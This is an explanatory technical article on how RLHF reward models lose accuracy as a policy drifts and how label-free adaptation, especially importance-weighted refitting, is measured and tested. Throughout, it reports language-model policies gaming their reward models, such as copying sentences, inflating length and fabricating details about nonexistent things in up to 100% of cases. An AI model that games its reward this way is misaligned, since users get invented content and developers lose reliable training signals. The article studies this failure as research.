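# Adapting reward models to a policy's own outputs without new human labels

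## Why does a reward model lose accuracy as the policy changes, and what is left to learn from without new labels?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model makes RLHF affordable by reducing the number of human judgements needed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scored two million responses per training run with a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human choices.

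A reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of responses from an early version of the language model. Training then changes what the language model writes, so the reward model becomes less accurate. Label-free adaptation updates the reward model for the new responses without new human preference labels.

### The pipeline

RLHF starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers fine-tune it on example prompts and answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The SFT model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and people mark the one they prefer.

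The usual training loss for the reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It treats the chance that a person prefers one response as a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the network gives 2.0 to the response the person chose and 1.0 to the other. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction to the network would be almost three times as strong. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

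The language model in training is the policy, a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. It begins as a copy of the SFT model. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from it, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective also contains a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the SFT model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

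For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x). With β = 0.1, a response that is 20 times as likely under π as under π_SFT loses 0.3 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is still valid.

### How training leaves the old labels behind

The penalty slows the policy's movement but doesn't stop it. The best policy under this objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the result. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their scores to a standard deviation of 1 and used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles. At those settings, if one response scores half a standard deviation above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of e^5, or about 150. Training can stop well short of this optimum,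 but it moves the policy towards it, and responses too rare to appear in the labeled pairs can become common.

Length is the easiest change to see. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed in which language models stand in for human annotators, average response length grew 2.3-fold, from 277.5 characters for the SFT model to 637.7 after reinforcement learning. Those figures are from the paper's appendix. Its main text mistakenly gives the second one in tokens (word fragments of around four characters in English), and Lang, Huang and Li (2024) repeat the error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. That would imply roughly ninefold growth, but the policies could not write more than 300 tokens. Growth can be larger in newer experiments. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) saw the average rise from 218 to 847 tokens in one setting.

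People like longer answers, up to a point. Human annotators in *AlpacaFarm* chose the longer response 62% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices will learn that length helps, but the labels only cover responses of the old length, so they don't show whether responses three times as long are even better.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) formalize this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model cannot represent the true preference exactly, the parameters that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on the SFT model's responses differ from those that minimize it on the current policy's responses, because training fits the network most closely to the responses in its training data. Parameters fitted to the SFT model's responses therefore do worse on the current policy's, and unlimited further labels on the SFT model's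 responses would not close the gap.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and score. Fitted to answers of 50 to 200 words, the line slopes upward and ranks nearly every pair correctly. If the policy then starts writing 800-word answers, the reward model gives them its highest scores. A more flexible network could fit the right curve, but without examples at 800 words, its scores there would be guesses.

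### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the source of the standard vocabulary. The gold reward is the preference that the reward model should capture, and the proxy reward is the score it gives. In the paper's experiments, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward in place of people. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Training past the gold reward's peak is overoptimization. An exploit is a kind of response with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. The KL penalty did no more in these experiments than early stopping would have done.

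Wang, Du and colleagues later trained small policies for 600 steps with a KL penalty and found that the gold reward mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how many comparisons stand behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the gold rewards of possible responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons, with the KL divergence capped at K, can raise the average gold reward by at most

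$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold, fit this shape closely. The logarithm makes extra labels a slow remedy. By simple arithmetic on the formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 11% if p is 1 and by 20% if p is 0.01. The theorem covers pairs chosen in advance, though, so it leaves open how much more a comparison of the latest policy's responses would be worth.

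*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a commercial product, Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, for which annotators regularly labeled new batches of responses. A reward model trained on labels through September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the human choices in that month's batch, but with only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing gives 50%. A reward model retrained on labels through December scored 74.2% on the December batch. The changing policy may not be the only cause of the drop, since the later comparisons may have been harder. An inaccurate score can also make a release look better than it is. The reward model rated one release's responses higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual range, yet a measure of how much active users engaged with the product fell by 2.9%.

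A reward model doesn't always lose accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy against a judge model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, using questions with an answer key. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. This result is encouraging but limited, because the run was short (in one run by Wang, Du and colleagues, the gold reward didn't peak until step 370) and correctness is probably easier to estimate than preference.

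### Asking people again

The direct remedy is to have people compare responses from the latest policy. Ziegler and colleagues sent new samples to labelers throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 more times in each run. In summarization, labelers preferred the results of this method to those of a run without fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, when both runs used 60,000 labels. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Fresh labels made no visible difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style.

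Collecting labels during training was also difficult, because labeling, reward modeling and reinforcement learning ran as one interlocking system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. By the time quality checks exposed a careless labeler, the reward model could already have trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

Batches are simpler to run, but they still take time and money. Human comparisons in *AlpacaFarm* cost about $300 per thousand. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 14 weekly batches totaling more than a million comparisons. As the policy improved, annotators found many more pairs too similar in quality to pick a clear winner, so the later labels were presumably less informative per dollar.

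*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labeling and retraining. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Label-free methods should therefore be compared with relabeling, which is expensive and only partly solves the problem.

### What is left to learn from

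Without new labels, four sources of information remain.

- The old labels. They record real human choices, though about the SFT model's responses.
- Policy samples, meaning responses drawn from the current policy with no human judgement attached. They are cheap, and they show where the reward model will have to work. By themselves they don't show which response is better, and for some errors there is a proof that no amount of them will help.
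- An assumption that a designer builds in, for example that deleting a key sentence makes an answer worse.
- The judgement of another model, which compares responses in place of a person.

Methods called "label-free" differ considerably in which of these they use. Ackermann and colleagues rely on the old labels and weight each old comparison according to how probable its two responses are under the current policy. This requires no new samples.

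Lang and colleagues learn from the old labels, policy samples and an assumption about those samples. In one version of their method, they draw ten responses to a prompt and group the ones that mean the same thing. If the largest group is large enough, they treat a response from it as better than a response from outside it. This preference depends entirely on the assumption that the most common answer is right, which is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for poetry. Their other version assumes that two responses to the same prompt share the information that matters for the task, and trains the reward model's internal representation on that basis.

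Another model's judgement can be the most informative of the four sources, but its results need the most careful interpretation. In a human check reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from language models alone reached 75% agreement on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for purely human annotation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, adds that a reward signal from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, which the policy can then exploit. Most judges also learned their preferences partly from human feedback that others had already collected, so a gain from such a method may reflect the quality of the judge more than the adaptation.

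### Unfamiliar responses and wrongly learned preferences

Whether a reward model can be adapted without new labels depends on why it is wrong. Its score for a response may be unreliable because the training pairs contained nothing similar, so the model is extrapolating. Reward models trained separately on the same labels will often give such a response different scores, so a developer can at least detect the problem. Alternatively, the reward model may have learned the wrong thing. In that case, the response can look ordinary, and separately trained reward models may all rank it too high.

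The summarization runs of Ziegler and colleagues clearly show a wrongly learned preference. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but were given no instructions about copying. They rewarded copied sentences because these are nearly always accurate and quick to check. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. These runs used continuous relabeling, but fresh labels did not remove the error because it came from the labels themselves.

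A reward model can also prefer the wrong response when the labelers are not at fault. Wang, Du and colleagues asked policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. On the SFT models' own responses, before any reinforcement learning, a reward model built on the language model Qwen scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty. Policies trained against it fabricated in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. A second reward model, built on Llama, was trained on comparisons from the same pool and had the same measured accuracy. Policies trained against that one fabricated in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

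Policy drift cannot explain the preference for invented details, since that preference was there from the start. Unfamiliarity may still have contributed, because questions about nonexistent things were rare in the training prompts. Length is probably a mixed case too, because the reward model learns a mild but genuine human preference for longer answers and then applies it to lengths that no annotator compared.

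## How is the repair of a reward model measured?

To check whether an update has repaired a reward model, researchers need to know which of the policy's new responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human comparisons for a test is expensive, so most experiments use a larger reward model in place of people.

### A simulated human

Gao and colleagues introduced this design. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had earlier trained on human comparisons. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against each smaller model, recording the gold score throughout but never using it in the optimization.

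They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the small reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but the picked responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own. The KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

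In both cases, a simple formula describes the gold reward's rise and fall. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β take different values in the two formulas. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β, so halving β lets optimization go twice as far and gain twice as much. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

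The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. If a developer splits a run into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, the final gold reward rises by βd log k, assuming α and β stay constant and the distances add up. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

Later experiments use newer gold models. Ackermann and colleagues used Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 nano, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for its larger ones. Two versions of Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model were the gold models in Aouad and colleagues' experiments and in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues,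 2025).

Gao and colleagues point out that the simulation cannot capture any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people actually want, so it cannot test for the wrongly learned preferences described in the previous section. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. Simulated labels usually contain too little noise, because the response with the higher gold score is always preferred. When Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of them changed. The relation between label count and peak gold reward kept its shape, but the data fit it slightly less closely.

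A gold model can also misjudge strange responses. Bukharin and colleagues found that the Nemotron model they used as gold sometimes gives high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle. If a policy drifts far enough, the gold score may also be unreliable.

### Gold agreement and the recovery fraction

The most direct measure of a reward model's accuracy is gold agreement on the current policy's outputs. Draw a prompt, draw two responses to it from the policy π, and check whether the reward model r ranks them the same way as the gold reward g:

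$$A(r,\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Guessing gives 50%.

Gold agreement depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a fair comparison tests the old and the updated reward model on the same responses. Ono and colleagues, for example, kept gold agreement higher without repairing the reward model, which their method leaves unchanged. The method calculates how much the model's final layer would have to change to move a response from above average to below average or the reverse, and it reduces or even reverses the influence of responses for which a small change would be enough. Under ordinary training, gold agreement fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from the SFT model. With their method it stayed around 60%. The method helped by keeping the policy among responses that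 the reward model could rank.

A gain in agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much was possible. The recovery fraction compares it with the gain from fresh labels on the same outputs:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{A_{\text{adapted}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{fresh}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

In an invented example, a reward model agrees with the gold reward on 62% of pairs from the current policy. After label-free adaptation it agrees on 66%, and a reward model trained with fresh labels agrees on 72%. Adaptation has gained 4 of the 10 points that fresh labels gain, so it has recovered 40% of that improvement. The 28% of pairs that the model trained with fresh labels still gets wrong don't count against the method.

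The fraction depends on how many fresh labels the comparison model received, so a paper should report that number with the result. The fraction also becomes unstable when fresh labels help little. If they had raised agreement only to 63%, a one-point gain would count as full recovery. Measuring the fraction precisely also takes many test pairs. If each reward model in the example were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 4-point gain would be about 4.2 points. Testing both on the same pairs usually narrows the margin, and a gold model can easily label 10,000 pairs.

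High agreement doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although some are harmless and a few even help training. For instance, ranking two poor responses in the wrong order matters little if both score well below average, because training makes both less likely. Variants of accuracy that account for harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak. A complete test would therefore report both gold agreement and the policy's final gold reward.

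Published results rarely include gold agreement on policy samples. Ackermann and colleagues define this measure but report it only for a toy task where each response is a point in a plane. For their language models, they report win rates, gold scores and KL divergence. Among the gold-model experiments described in this section, only Ono and colleagues plot gold agreement on policy samples for language models. Measurement is easier where answers can be checked. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses an answer key to test the reward on all 25,600 responses from each training run. The reward's stated probability of correctness was off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional score from the same underlying model.

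The adaptation experiments described in this section also didn't train a reward model on new gold labels for the policy's latest outputs. Without this fresh-label comparison, we can't calculate a recovery fraction for any of them. The omission is strange, since a gold model can produce labels with very little effort.

### What papers report instead

The most common substitute is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed reference. It measures the policy, so it depends on the rest of the training run as well as on the quality of the reward model. Two papers that share an author show how much the rest of the run can matter. Both trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with the same Skywork model as gold and human-written summaries as the reference. Their SFT models had similar win rates, 18% and 16%. Ordinary reinforcement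 learning then reached 62.9% for Ackermann and colleagues but only 21.0% for Ono and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and KL penalty. The new method of Ono and colleagues reached 60.0%, which is 39 points above their own baseline but still below the other paper's.

Other papers plot the gold score against KL divergence to show how much quality a method gets for a given amount of drift. This works for comparing runs of a single method but can mislead when comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also increase the divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the reward model's score.

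Some researchers measure repair by counting the training steps before quality starts to decline. Bukharin and colleagues added deliberately misleading responses to the reward model's training data, which increased this count two- to threefold. However, the best gold reward in their simulated setting rose only slightly. Delaying the decline mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. A policy that learned more slowly would also decline later, even if the reward model hadn't been repaired.

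It therefore helps to compare policies both at their best checkpoints and at the end of training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this for a method that uses a language model to find exploits during training and write penalties for them. They have no gold model and rely on outside benchmarks. On a test of counseling conversations, their policy scored 0.45 points above the baseline near the end of training, but only 0.23 points above it when they compared the best checkpoints. About half of the apparent gain came from the baseline's decline, which early stopping would have avoided.

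Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker finds a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly. It depends on how success is defined and who judges it. Bukharin and colleagues tested an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. It succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts when any reversed ranking counted, but on none when the gold score also had to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the SFT model's average. When they used their own attack, a policy trained to produce misleading responses, against the Nemotron model, the success rate was 83% according to human annotators, 71% according to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B, possibly because the adversarial responses also fooled the language-model judges. A low rate after retraining shows that this attack no longer works, but it is weak evidence of how well the reward model ranks the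 ordinary responses that a policy produces.

The last measure is accuracy on a benchmark of response pairs. It is easy to run and reproduce, but the pairs come from other models and never change. The score can also stay nearly the same whether or not the repair works. The adversarial training of Bukharin and colleagues made reinforcement learning much more stable, but raised accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Baldo and colleagues saw equally flat test accuracy after retraining that did not stop the policy from finding exploits.

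### Controls for a fair test

Most of these measures describe the trained policy, so an experiment has to rule out other reasons the policy might have improved. Five controls matter most for this.

- Equal training. Ackermann and colleagues gave plain reinforcement learning and the three-round version of their method 300,000 training samples each, but gave only 200,000 to a competing method by Lang and colleagues. The fairer comparison is with their own two-round version, which also used 200,000 and still won, with 71.4% against 57.1%. Computing time is worth reporting too: the adversarial method of Bukharin and colleagues took three times as many GPU hours as ordinary RLHF.

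- The same KL reference. Some methods measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model whenever they update the reward model. This loosens the constraint and can raise the gold reward by itself, as an ablation by Ackermann and colleagues showed. The baseline should therefore change its reference at the same moments.

- A reward model retrained without the new ingredient. A policy learns to exploit the errors of one particular network. Training another network on the same old labels will produce somewhat different errors, and the policy may improve for that reason alone. This is an inference, but Bukharin and colleagues provide some support for it: they could reliably find responses on which two reward models disagreed strongly, although the two differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. The control should use the same labels, schedule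 and retraining times as the method under test, and leave out only its weights, pseudo-labels or edited pairs.

- Several seeds. In the tests by Ackermann and colleagues, the win rate of the competing method had a standard deviation of 9.7 points across three seeds, yet most of their other comparisons rest on a single run. Even three can be too few. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, Ono and colleagues report 72.0% for their method and 63.6% for the baseline, but given the spread between runs, that difference is less than twice its standard error.

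- A judge unrelated to the training signal. If a language model supplies pseudo-labels and then grades the result, the policy may simply have learned that model's taste. Baldo and colleagues faced this problem, because the model that wrote their penalties, GLM 5.2, also graded the counseling benchmark. They repeated the grading with other judges, and with one of them, Kimi-K3, the gap at the end of training was 0.46 points instead of 0.45. Choosing settings can leak information in a similar way. Ono and colleagues picked the settings of every method by its gold win rate, which treats the methods equally but relies on a signal that a developer without new labels would not have.

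## Can the old human labels be reweighted to fit the new outputs?

Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, uses importance weighting to refit the reward model, so that the old comparisons closest to the policy's current output count for more.

### The weight for a preference pair

Suppose the training examples z come from a distribution P₀, but the loss ℓ matters on a different distribution P₁. The two are linked by an identity:

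$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\big[\ell(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\left[\frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)}\,\ell(z)\right]$$

The ratio is the importance weight. An example that is three times as common under P₁ counts three times.

For a reward model, one example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Its probability is the chance of drawing the prompt, times the chance that the policy writes each of the two responses, times the chance that a person prefers the first to the second. Dividing the probability under the current policy π by the probability under the SFT model gives

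$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l|x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l|x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l|x)}$$

The human choice probability cancels out of the weight because it depends only on the two texts, not on which model wrote them. So a developer can compute the weight by running the current policy and the SFT model over the old responses. If the policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

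The calculation requires response probabilities from the model that wrote the old responses, which developers often don't have for public preference datasets. It also requires that this model could have written anything the current policy writes. Language models technically meet this condition because they give every possible text some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion won't appear among a few hundred thousand pairs, and reweighting can't add missing comparisons. If the SFT model never produced a certain exploit or anything like it, the reweighted labels contain no evidence against it.

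### Why weighting needs an imperfect reward model

The statistical theory comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. In large samples, weighting helps under this shift only if the model cannot represent that relation exactly.

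Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that a model able to represent the truth has the same best parameters before and after the inputs shift. For any single input, no parameters predict the output better on average than the true ones, so the same holds for every mixture of inputs. Ordinary training will find the true parameters given enough data, and weights would only add noise.

Reweighting can help when the reward model is too simple to fit the whole curve, like the straight-line model from the first section, where people prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that. Suppose 950 of 1,000 old pairs compare answers below 400 words and 50 compare answers above it. An unweighted line slopes upward because most of the pairs compare short answers. If the policy now writes mostly long answers, the weights might be 0.1 for each short pair and 18.1 for each long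 one. The 50 long pairs then carry 90% of the total weight, so the line slopes downward and ranks most of the policy's new answers correctly. A network that could fit the whole curve would have learned both the rise and the fall from the unweighted pairs.

The reward model in Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments is plausibly imperfect in this way, since it has 1 billion parameters and imitates a gold model with 8 billion.

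### How many labels survive the weighting

In the length example, the refitted line depends almost entirely on 50 pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows the cost of such large weights. Let θ̃ be the parameters fitted to N weighted pairs and θ* the best possible parameters for the current policy's responses. If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

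$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

L_π is the Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's responses, and 𝔑_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise in N examples. Both terms shrink as N grows, so with unlimited labels the weighted fit reaches the best one. But W, the largest weight, multiplies both terms, so if it grows tenfold, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many pairs.

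With the paper's dataset of 278,496 pairs, scores between −1 and 1 (so that C is 2.13), and δ set to 5%, the second term of the bound alone is about 0.011 × W. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative once W passes about 63. Weights for language models easily exceed this. For example, if the policy becomes 10% more likely to write each token in two 50-token responses, the weight of that pair is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

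The average behavior of the weights is just as discouraging. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples a weighted sample is worth is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the length example, the effective sample size is 61 out of 1,000 pairs. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, n pairs have an effective sample size of about n·e^(−s²). With s = 2, that is about 18 for 1,000 pairs and about 5,100 for the full dataset of 278,496.

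Longer responses make this worse, because each token contributes another factor to the weight. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, shows that the average squared weight grows exponentially with sequence length when the factors are independent. If each token's log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 tokens give s = 2. At 200 tokens, s² is 8 and the full dataset has an effective size of only 93 pairs.

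Under the same normal assumption, s = 2 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1 between the policy and the SFT model. The runs that Ackermann and colleagues plot reach divergences of several tens. Chen and colleagues add that the number of samples required for importance weighting grows exponentially with the divergence. At a KL divergence of 10 per response, or 20 per pair, it would take on the order of e²⁰ pairs, or nearly 500 million.

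Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error of an unweighted reward model on the policy's responses. The bound multiplies the error on the old responses by a coefficient based on the χ² divergence, which is the average squared weight minus one. So when the policy drifts far enough to make an unweighted reward model unreliable, few of the old labels are useful for correcting it.

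### Flattened and relative weights

Statisticians usually accept some bias in exchange for steadier weights. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, where η = 1 is the full correction and η = 0 is no correction. Relative weighting replaces P₀ in the denominator with a mixture of the two distributions, which caps the weight. Ackermann and colleagues use both:

$$w = \left(\frac{P_1}{\alpha P_0 + (1-\alpha)P_1}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\quad \eta = 0.001$$

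An exponent of 0.001 removes almost all of the correction. Without the mixture, a pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the current policy (a log ratio of 100) gets a weight of e^0.1, or about 1.1. The mixture caps the ratio at 1/(1 − α) = 10, so no pair in the language model experiments can get a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair with a log ratio of −100 still gets a weight of about 0.90.

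Such weights would not reverse the line's direction in the length example. Even if every short pair had a log ratio of −100 and every long pair +100, flattening alone would raise the long pairs' share of the total weight only from 5% to 6%. Weights this mild can matter where the old labels are almost evenly split. If half the labels favored some feature and half opposed it, with weights of 1.002 on one side and 0.90 on the other, the reward model would learn a score difference of about 0.1, or a 52.5% preference.

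Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their exponent is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token-level ratios, since responses in one of their tasks have 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens uses an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, so theirs is about nine times weaker.

They also tried larger exponents with two rounds of training. Without the mixture, the win rate was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The win rate shows no trend as η increases, even though a log ratio of 100 gives a weight of 1.1 at η = 0.001 and 20 at η = 0.03. They did not test η = 0, which would retrain the reward model without weights.

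*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the usual ways to choose the exponent, an information criterion or importance-weighted cross-validation. The best exponent depends on how far the data have shifted, how noisy the labels are and how badly the model is misspecified. Both methods could work with old labels alone, but at the drift calculated above, cross-validation would probably be as unstable as the weights.

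### The training procedure

In theory, the reward model needs new weights after every policy update. That would take far too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues update the weights in rounds.

1. Train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses, by which point its reward has roughly stopped rising.
2. Compute the weights of all the old pairs under the current policy, and refit the reward model to the weighted pairs.
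3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, on the grounds that the refitted reward model should be most accurate near it.
4. Reset the optimizer and the value function, a network that predicts the expected reward and was trained on the old reward model's scores.

Reinforcement learning takes most of the time. On eight A100 GPUs, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary training on the same number of samples. Each refit took 52 minutes, including about 10 to compute the weights.

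Ackermann and colleagues found that longer rounds between refits gave a higher final gold score, and also a higher score for the same KL divergence. If outdated weights were the main problem, more frequent refits should have helped instead. The researchers suspect the cause is the value function, which remains inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset. They may well be right, but their experiments still don't confirm the theory's prediction about timing.

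### Results

The method works as intended on the toy task from the previous section. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the plane of responses, and the reward model, a network with four hidden units, is too small to fit it. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights here. Gold agreement fell as the policy moved and recovered after the weighted refit. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

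The language model experiments use heavily flattened weights. On TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task from the previous section, Pythia 1B reached a win rate of 73.6%, averaged over three seeds, after three rounds of the new method, compared with 62.9% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In single runs, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 47.3% to 75.4% for Pythia 2.8B. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgement, Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

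The gains were smaller on instructions from *AlpacaFarm*, where Pythia 1B went from 21.3% to 24.5% and Qwen from 66.1% to 69.5%. These were also single runs. Responses in this version of the dataset had at most 106 tokens, so the policy had little room to exploit a preference for length.

### What produced the gain?

Each round changes the reward model, the KL reference and the value function. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately, using Pythia 1B on TL;DR with one seed.

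| Training | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points, about two thirds of the 12.1 points that the full method gained in three rounds. The full method was ahead of this variant by 1.1 points after two rounds and 4.2 after three. In the three-seed experiment, the win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-round method, so a 4-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

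Even if those 4 points are real, they could come from retraining rather than from the weights. The paper does not include the necessary control, a reward model retrained on the same schedule with equal weights. The appendices extend the single-seed run to five rounds, where it reached 74.9%, but that run has no matching control either.

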